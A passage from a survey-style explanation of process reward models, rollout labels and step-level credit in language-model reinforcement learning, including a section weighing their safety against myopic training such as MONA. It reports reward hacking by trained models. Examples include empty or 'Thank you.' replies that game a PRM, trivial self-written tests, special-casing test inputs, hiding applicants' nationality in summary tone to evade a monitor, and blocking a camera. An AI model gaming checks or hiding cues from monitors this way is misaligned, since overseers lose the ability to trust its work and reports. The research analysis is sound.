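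With Delta, the process rewards for a whole solution add up to the PRM's score for its first step, so Delta still favours solutions whose first step the PRM scores highly. Gao and colleagues' small policy reached 31.4% on MATH when trained with Delta and Clip together, less than a percentage point higher than when trained on the answer check alone.

### Adding the policy's own advantages

Another option is to keep the outcome reward and add each step's advantage under the policy itself as a bonus to that step's credit. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO change the probability of each step according to a weight. When the outcome is the only reward, the weight for step a after prefix s is, on average, the action value Q(s, a).

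Subtracting V(s) from that weight doesn't alter the average update. The probabilities of all possible next steps must add up to 1, so an equal push on every one of them cancels out. The weight can therefore be written as the advantage, A(s, a). Adding α times the advantage gives

A(s, a) + αA(s, a) = (1 + α)A(s, a)

For example, suppose the policy chooses equally often between two steps with action values of 0.8 and 0.4. V(s) is 0.6, so the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. With α = 1, the weights become +0.4 and −0.4. This doubles the size of the update without changing its direction, just as doubling the learning rate would in plain gradient training.

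This result applies to the average update with exact advantages. A real update uses a limited sample of solutions, and a single outcome is a noisy signal about each step. Advantages estimated from extra rollouts can reduce that noise, so the policy may learn more from each update. This benefit comes from measuring outcomes more precisely, and the advantages add no information about whether a step is valid beyond its effect on the policy's success.

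*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit to steps, describes a related result from a method called Process Reward Learning. When the training objective includes a bonus for varied output, the best step reward is again an advantage, but one measured under the optimal policy for that objective. That policy isn't available when training starts, so its advantages would contain information that the current policy's advantages lack.

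### Progress under a prover

Setlur and colleagues look for that extra information in a different model, which they call the prover. They measure how much a step raises the prover's chance of finishing the solution correctly, and they name the PRMs that predict this change "process advantage verifiers". If Q^π is the action value under the policy and A^μ the advantage under the prover, each step's weight is

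Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

In Setlur and colleagues' method, a step gets credit only for its own progress. If training also credited each step with all the later progress, the prover would have no effect on the average update, because its advantages over a whole solution also add up to the outcome minus a constant. Suppose a policy can set up the right equation but never solves it. Every attempt earns an outcome reward of 0, so outcome training learns nothing from them. If the prover can solve the equation, the step that sets it up still earns credit.

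This credit is no longer potential-based shaping, so it can change which policy is optimal. For example, one step from a prefix might always lead the policy to the right answer but lower the prover's chances by 0.3, while another succeeds 90% of the time and raises the prover's chances by 0.2. With α = 1 the weights are 0.7 and 1.1, so training favours the step that works less often for the policy. The prover's chances are also still measured by final answers, so a step that raises them earns credit whether or not it is valid.

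The prover has to be moderately strong. A very weak one fails from almost every prefix and a very strong one succeeds from almost every prefix, so in both cases the advantages are close to zero. Setlur and colleagues often use best-of-K versions of the policy as provers, which succeed if any of K attempts succeeds. The table shows how much the scores of two possible next steps differ under different provers.

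| Policy's success rates after the two steps | Gap for the policy | Gap for best-of-4 | Gap for best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 1% | 4 points | 15 points | 53 points |
| 50% and 20% | 30 points | 35 points | 0.1 points |

The best K therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the policy. Setlur and colleagues prove a more general result for small updates. Leaving out constants, the policy's improvement is at least

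variance of A^μ + average of (A^μ × A^π)

where both terms run over the next steps that the policy might take. The variance is large when the prover clearly separates good steps from bad ones. The second term is negative when the prover prefers steps that are worse for the policy. The proof assumes exact advantages and a policy that can adjust every step after every prefix separately, which no language model can.

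The experiments fit the theory. In beam search with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the 27-billion-parameter policy, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the policy itself. A PRM trained on hard labels from four of the policy's own rollouts also learns the best-of-4 prover's value, so subtracting the PRM's previous score from its current one estimates progress.

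In reinforcement learning, training with rewards that included progress raised accuracy over the starting policy by 11% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 15% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Both beat policies trained on outcome rewards alone by more than 7%, and the method was five to six times as sample-efficient. The smallest model was the best prover for both policies, even though both soon became stronger than the prover. The sample-efficiency figure excludes the rollouts used to train the verifier.

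When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the prover's value instead of its advantage, the policies learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and converged to poor solutions. Restating the problem doesn't change a capable prover's chance of success, so the step has a high value even though it makes no progress.

In an ideal update that covered every possible next step, the two rewards would have the same effect, because they differ by the same amount for every step that follows a given prefix. Real training samples only a few steps, and a large positive reward makes whichever steps are sampled more likely.

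Another team found progress useful for training a PRM to judge solutions. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, adding a prover's progress to the rollout labels raised a PRM's score on PRMBench from 38.8 to 49.6, but making the labels took 2.4 times as many tokens.

### Crediting the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute the collapse of policies trained with PRMs to summing step scores. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps get 0. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.3, the first three each get −0.6. A solution therefore no longer scores higher just for having more steps: ten steps at 0.9 score 0.9 in total, while three at 0.95 score 0.95.

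Rollout labels aren't the only cause of the trouble. Cheng and colleagues used a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels, and when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on its summed scores, training collapsed by the 25th update. By the 80th, average accuracy on five test sets was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. In one example, summing made the policy more likely to write introductory thinking and less likely to write the solution steps that contained errors. A policy can respond to that incentive by thinking aloud without ever solving the problem.

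With minimum-form credit, training on the same PRM brought the policy to 49.3% without any reference answers, slightly above the 48.3% from training on the answer check. It also took about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH500, so good step scores can speed up learning.

But every policy trained with the PRM as its only reward eventually learned to exploit it, in one case after 270 updates. Some replied only "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. The PRM scores each step without access to later text, so it gave such a remark a high score even though no solution followed. A value function could also score the remark highly, because a completer that starts from "Thank you." can still solve the problem. It would avoid this mistake only if it treated the remark as a finished answer, whose value is 0.

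Cheng and colleagues prevented this by supplying reference answers for about a tenth of the problems. The average score rose to 53.3%, five points above training on the answer check alone. Most of that lead comes from AMC23, a competition set of only 40 problems, where the score was 82.5% against 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. All the reported scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run. The result is stronger evidence that checking some answers stabilises training than that combining process rewards with answer checks beats answer checks alone.

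Even with some reference answers, training collapsed at update 365 when Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards for another policy. Five updates earlier, the policy had started writing long, repetitive responses that still passed the answer check. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the same kinds of behaviour across the literature: meaningless repetition, very few steps, and reasoning that never solves the problem.

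### Why DeepSeek-R1 dropped PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built with several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The team tried PRMs early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the stated reasons:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
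- A learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" (the policy exploits flaws in the reward), and the PRM needs a retraining pipeline.

Rollout labels partly address the first two objections, because a rollout can start at any point in a solution and counting successes doesn't require anyone to judge the step. Peiyi Wang, the first author of *Math-Shepherd*, also co-wrote *DeepSeek-R1*, so the R1 team knew the method well.

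The last objection is harder to answer with rollouts. As the policy changes, it writes solutions unlike those the PRM learned from, and training rewards it for finding the ones that the PRM overrates. New rollouts can update the PRM, but they require more compute. The objection isn't specific to step scores, though. DeepSeek used no neural reward model of any kind for this reasoning training, because it found that such models may suffer from reward hacking at large scale.

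"Inevitably" is stronger than the later evidence supports. Cheng et al. saw exploitation in every PRM-only run, but they and Gao et al. kept training stable by bounding the step rewards and including true outcomes. The policies in both studies had at most 7 billion parameters and trained for far less time than a frontier model, so the objection may still hold at DeepSeek's scale.

### Step rewards in 2026

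Drawing fresh rollouts during training avoids both relying on an outdated PRM and the errors of a learned scorer. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is worth the extra tokens. Their baseline was GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation), which samples several solutions to a problem and makes those with above-average outcomes more likely, giving every token in a solution the same credit. To get step rewards, they cut each solution at five points, drew four continuations from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in success rate from its start to its end.

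The method therefore estimates the policy's own advantages. According to the theory, exact advantages would not change the direction of the average update but could reduce noise. After equal numbers of updates, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy trained with step rewards was indeed 1.5 points more accurate on MATH problems.

The step-reward method generates twenty continuations for each solution the policy trains on, each about half as long as a solution. These continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens. On the same token budget, plain GRPO made 584 updates to the step-reward method's 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. At equal training time, GRPO led by 7.8 points. With one continuation per cut instead of four, its lead shrank to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time. The step-reward method also lost to GRPO at equal tokens on the three Qwen3 models tested.

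Singh and colleagues also found that a step reward can lower accuracy even when it pushes the policy in a direction that should raise it. In a separate experiment where they weighted the step reward heavily, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, although the part of the update that simply reweighting whole solutions couldn't produce stayed almost perfectly aligned with an independent estimate of how to improve accuracy. They suspect that the policy over-optimised the reward.

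These results don't settle the question for trained PRMs, which use rollouts only to make the training labels. The main matched-budget experiments also used small models and solutions of at most 768 tokens. On longer solutions, a single outcome gives less information about each step, so better credit assignment might help more, but each continuation would also take more compute.

Other recent methods make step scores depend on real outcomes. PRIME keeps retraining its reward model on checked answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists several hybrids, including Posterior-GRPO, a code-generation method. Its process reward depends on the result of running the program, so a policy can't get that reward by writing plausible reasoning alone.

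For agents that act over many turns, step credit still usually comes from the outcome. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes a family of methods that starts with GiGPO. GiGPO groups identical states from different runs and compares how those runs ended to credit individual actions. This replaces extra rollouts with runs the agent has already made, but the signal is the same as in a rollout label.

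*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) criticises methods that learn step scores from outcomes more generally. Some treat every step in a solution alike, and others let a step's score depend on what comes after it, so neither ties credit to whether the step is correct. The paper's alternative still learns from outcomes, but it learns how to divide credit among steps while learning the scores.

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* instead bases step credit on the judgment of a general-purpose model, which estimates probabilities about each step without extra training for the task. Training then adds the resulting credit to the outcome-based advantage. Unlike the group comparisons, this method can give two steps different credit even when every run that contains them ends the same way.

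## Do rollout labels keep the safety benefits claimed for process supervision?

The experiments on search and training mostly measured how many answers were correct. Early advocates of process supervision also wanted it for safety, and rollout labels keep only some of the safety benefits they hoped for. The labels still give credit to individual steps, but they don't select for reasoning that people understand. Developers also can't make them without an outcome to check, and the labels do little to discourage a policy from gaming that check. The loss is probably small in mathematics with reliable answers. It is larger for coding agents and other systems that can influence how their work is checked.

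The safety argument is older than PRM800K. *The spectrum* (2022) is part of the essay "Supervise Process, not Outcomes", which both Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues cite. It was published by Ought, which was building AI tools to support research and reasoning. *The spectrum* contrasts trusting a system because it has worked well before with trusting it because each part of what it does is the right thing to do. Engineers relied on the second ground for the James Webb Space Telescope. They had no record of earlier copies unfolding in space, but they expected it to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and used well-understood modules.

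### Credit for individual steps

Lightman and colleagues believe their PRM beat their ORM because step labels show more precisely where a solution goes wrong. On a hard problem, most solutions contain a mistake, so a model learns very little from being told that one more is wrong. If 95% of solutions fail, learning that a particular one failed provides about 0.07 bits of information, while learning which of ten steps contains the first mistake provides up to 3.3 bits.

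Rollout labels can supply that position without anyone reading the steps, as the soft labels did in the pens example. They therefore keep this benefit, but it is weakest on hard problems, where completers often fail even from sound steps. Lightman and colleagues' argument implies that the benefit matters most on those problems.

### Reasoning that people endorse

Uesato and colleagues argue that process-based feedback both requires human understanding and encourages it. In their example, a developer can optimise a computer chip's layout for power consumption and area without knowing why it works, but judging each design decision takes an expert. The expert's judgments then select for decisions that experts can understand. Lightman and colleagues similarly expect written reasoning to be easier to interpret if training rewards a process that people endorse.

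Rollout labels remove the need for a person to judge each step, and the safety benefit depends on that judgment. For example, a program could label each decision in a chip layout by completing the layout eight times from that point and measuring the power consumption. The resulting chip might be excellent even though no engineer can explain its design.

Uesato and colleagues counted reasoning errors only in solutions with correct final answers, because they worried most about mistakes that an easy check would miss. A rollout label averages the results of an easy check, whether the final answer is correct, over completions sampled from a step. A mistaken step therefore gets a higher label the more often its completions still reach the correct answer.

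Rollout labels may indirectly encourage clearer steps, since a step can earn a high label only if the completer can continue from it. But this only makes the step usable by another language model, which may respond to cues that people overlook.

Human labels don't guarantee much safety either, because the people who give them judge only the written steps. Uesato and colleagues caution that these steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning, especially when deception is possible.

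Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues found that their PRM chose answers better than their ORM, so they described process supervision as having a negative alignment tax. They hoped developers would adopt it for its performance, with safety as a side effect. Rollout labels weaken this argument because developers can now get step scores without anyone judging a step.

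### Tasks whose outcomes are hard to check

Ought wanted AI to help with long-range forecasting, government policy and AI alignment research, where outcome data are "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. Its example is a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. They might clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each one is a randomised trial on similar people, discard those with a high risk of bias and summarise the rest. A reviewer can judge each step without knowing whether the supplements will help.

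Rollout labelling needs that missing fact, and how hard it is to get depends on the task. For a 30-year forecast, waiting 30 years once would settle every rollout, since all of them predict the same event. For a policy plan, each rollout proposes a different course of action, so someone would have to carry out every one, or 80 policies for eight rollouts from each of ten steps.

A developer could instead train a PRM on mathematics and apply it to policy plans. The accuracy of its scores would then depend on how well it generalises, which would be hard to test without known outcomes for those plans.

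The cost advantage of rollouts depends on automatic checking, so it is also weaker on tasks without easily checked answers. Lightman and colleagues point out that deciding whether a solution to such a task is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. A person who has assigned an outcome label this way has therefore already found the step label.

### Gaming the check

Ought mainly worries that training uses measurements that don't fully separate "things seem good" from "things are good". As systems become more capable, corrupting the measurement may become easier for them than doing the task. Process supervision was supposed to avoid this by not relying on the measurement.

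Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly. If training rewards total user satisfaction, the assistant may steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action separately, the assistant might still shift users' preferences, but a later rise in satisfaction would not increase the reward for the earlier action. Rollout labels would bring that reward back, because each action's label would be the average satisfaction that follows it, including any gain from changing what users want.

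In a coding example with invented numbers, a model has found a bug and can either repair it or add code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Half of the rollouts pass the visible tests after the repair, because the rest of the program still needs work, while 95% pass after the other change. If the policy currently chooses the repair nine times out of ten and also serves as the completer, its chance of passing before the choice is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.545.

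| Next step | Soft-label target | Chance of a hard label of 1 (8 rollouts) | Advantage | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the bug | 0.50 | 99.6% | −0.045 | accepts |
| Special-case the tests | 0.95 | over 99.9% | +0.405 | rejects |

The soft label is higher for the cheating step than for the honest repair, and the hard label barely distinguishes the two. The honest repair has a negative advantage, so training on advantages would make the policy less likely to attempt it. Better estimates wouldn't help, because these figures are exact.

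Hidden tests would help if the special-cased program fails them, but only by improving the outcome check, which would benefit any outcome-trained model. Uesato and colleagues object that this strategy, patching the metric whenever someone notices a new trick, works only for tricks that people can detect. The reviewer's advantage is similarly limited, since someone who reads the change will reject obvious special-casing but might miss a well-disguised version.

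A learned scorer also gives the policy something new to exploit. Bhat (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argues that PRMs reintroduce the opacity and vulnerability to gaming that developers had removed by checking outcomes with a program. A policy trained on a rollout-trained PRM can raise its reward by fooling the tests used to produce the labels, or by finding text that the PRM overrates. The policies that learned to answer "Thank you." had found such text, though their PRM was trained on human labels.

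### Training each step on its own reward

Even good step judgments may not stop a policy from gaming its reward if training credits each step with later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning assigns credit this way so that a policy can learn to give up some reward now for more later, but the policy can also learn to take steps that set up a trick to gain reward later.

Myopic training removes the mechanism by crediting each step only with its own reward. By itself this would make a policy short-sighted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, therefore add a forecast made by an overseer. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two training objectives for a step are:

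ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer approves a step if it looks useful for the rest of the task, so any planning that the training encourages has to make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA's objective, a policy choosing a step can gain by influencing the current state, reward and approval but not later ones, whereas under ordinary training it can gain by influencing all of them.

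In one of their experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The program's reward was mainly the fraction of those tests it passed. Both training methods used the same rewards.

After about 500 updates, the model with ordinary training was writing trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it repeated one test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Each test was valid, so judging the test-writing step on its own missed the problem. The MONA-trained model sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on tests the researchers had held back.

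MONA would not stop the cheating in the invented coding example, because special-casing the tests takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own task, where the model could hard-code the expected outputs when it writes the program. Only judging that step well would prevent the hard-coding. They recommend making steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately.

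### How a forecast of success brings the later results back

Myopic training has this effect only if the reward for a step doesn't depend on later results. Suppose the reward is the value of the prefix after the step. A policy that maximizes only this reward will choose the step with the highest expected final reward, as a far-sighted policy would. Rewarding the change in value instead would lead to the same choice.

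Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value function of the best possible policy, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the original reward. They present this as evidence that myopic training can be competitive. But if the original reward has a flaw, the best policy for it is the one that gains the most reward by exploiting that flaw, and approval that perfectly forecasts this reward would lead the myopic policy to the same behaviour.

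For this reason they require that approval not depend on observing what an action leads to. They say this rules out several automatic ways of producing step-level feedback, and cite *Math-Shepherd* among other papers.

They also tested what happens when approval does depend on results. Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected. Each decision earned +1 if it was the rewarded one and −1 if it wasn't, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

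With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 while hardly ever triggering the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, it called the Welsh woman's debt-to-income ratio very low and warned that the English woman had very little disposable income. With MONA, the score stayed at about the level possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect the decisions.

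Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the rater's approval of the summary with the reward from a rollout, in which a frozen copy of a model read the summary and made the decision. Training was still myopic, but the tone of the summaries again indicated nationality, and the frozen model's decisions again depended on it.

This comes close to a direct test of rollout labels. The approval is a soft label based on one rollout, with the frozen model as the completer. The summary also shows how a step can help a completer for a reason a human reader would miss.

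The evidence still illustrates a mechanism but gives little indication of how often it occurs. The tasks have only two steps, and nationality predicts the rewarded decision perfectly by design. In the programming task, the researchers prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it. The hidden code in the loan task also may not be an attempt to evade the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality through tone instead of mentioning it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject.

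Approval can take future outcomes into account and still be safe. In a third experiment, a simulated agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, but could get more reward by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing in both. The approval came from the value function of a policy that behaved as intended. The myopic agent learned to push in one box, while agents with longer planning horizons learned to block the camera. The value function was safe to use because the researchers could specify exactly what they wanted and calculate values for it, whereas a developer labelling real tasks has only the outcome check.

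Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. An overseer who predicts how useful an action will be, without seeing what follows, is one of the safer sources. A riskier one is an AI system that completes the task in a simulator, where the result determines the approval. They say this gives up most of MONA's benefits, and that with a perfect simulator the incentives would resemble those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Rollout labelling in mathematics fits the perfect-simulator case, since a sampled continuation is a real attempt at a solution.

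A more accurate forecaster wouldn't necessarily help. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market about the loan summaries. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in them and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that anything was wrong. A PRM trained on rollout labels has the same defect, because its training rewards accurate forecasts of success and doesn't penalize high scores for steps that lead to illegitimate success.

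### Replies in defence of rollout labels

Human judges also look ahead. The labelling rules in both early studies required some foresight, and approval in MONA is explicitly a forecast. But a person who predicts that a step will help usually needs to see why it would, so they would not reward a trick that works for reasons nobody understands. Rollout labels reward such a trick as soon as it works. Human forecasts can still be manipulated, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a MONA-trained policy has an incentive to make its current step look more useful to the rater than it is.

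In mathematics, most of these hazards are small. An algebra step can't change the answer key or alter a user's preferences. Uesato and colleagues expected process-based and outcome-based feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because wrong steps usually lead to a wrong final answer. The remaining hazard is unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer, which is common on olympiad problems. This matters to students and anyone who wants to reuse the argument, but much less to someone who only needs the answer.

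Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that outcome-based feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success. Mathematics problems with reference answers come close to having such a measure, so using rollout labels for them loses little. But nearly all the evidence for rollout-trained PRMs comes from such problems, and it would be much the same whether or not rollout labels kept the safety benefits.

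A frozen completer also limits what a policy can exploit, because the two can't learn a private code together. Farquhar and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving a frozen decision-maker the summaries from different stages of ordinary training. Early in training, the frozen model got nearly as much reward as the policy did when it made the decisions itself, so the hidden cues already worked on an untrained reader. Later the policy did much better than the frozen model, because it had learned to read its own summaries better. Freezing the completer would prevent that later improvement, but the policy could still use the cues that worked early in training.

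Most rollout-trained PRMs have a second safeguard, because developers make the labels before they train the policy. If the policy invents a new trick, no rollout will have tested it, so the PRM won't have been trained to reward it. Retraining the PRM on the policy's recent work, a common remedy for reward hacking, can undermine this safeguard. If developers label that work with new rollouts, the labels will train the PRM to reward any trick that now passes the check.

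Relying on approval can also rule out good actions that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it, whereas rollouts could have revealed its value. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such moves difficult or impossible to learn, and they don't recommend MONA for current systems. For now they prefer better monitoring, though they warn that training directly against a monitor can teach a policy to evade it.

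The hardest objection concerns agents. Bhat summarises earlier research as finding that the correctness of an agent's individual action, unlike that of a step in mathematics, isn't clear-cut and has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. For example, the only reason for an agent to search a codebase before running it, rather than afterwards, may be that this order works better. If so, human judges have no step correctness to assess, and a rollout may be the best available evidence.

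A judge can still assess beforehand whether an action looks sensible. For business decisions, Ought suggests imitating actions that a supervisor endorses in advance, with AI tools helping the supervisor evaluate the options. It also describes a compromise in which a predictor of long-term results chooses only between actions that look about equally good to people. A rollout-trained PRM could be that predictor. In the coding example, it would not compare the two steps, because the reviewer would already have rejected the special-casing.

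Bhat's method automatically checks some properties of a step, such as whether a tool call is well-formed and whether actions respect their dependencies. These checks need neither rollouts nor a reviewer, but a well-formed command can still overwrite the test file. A reviewer can reject that command without knowing how the task will end, even if nobody can tell whether the agent's previous ten actions were correct.
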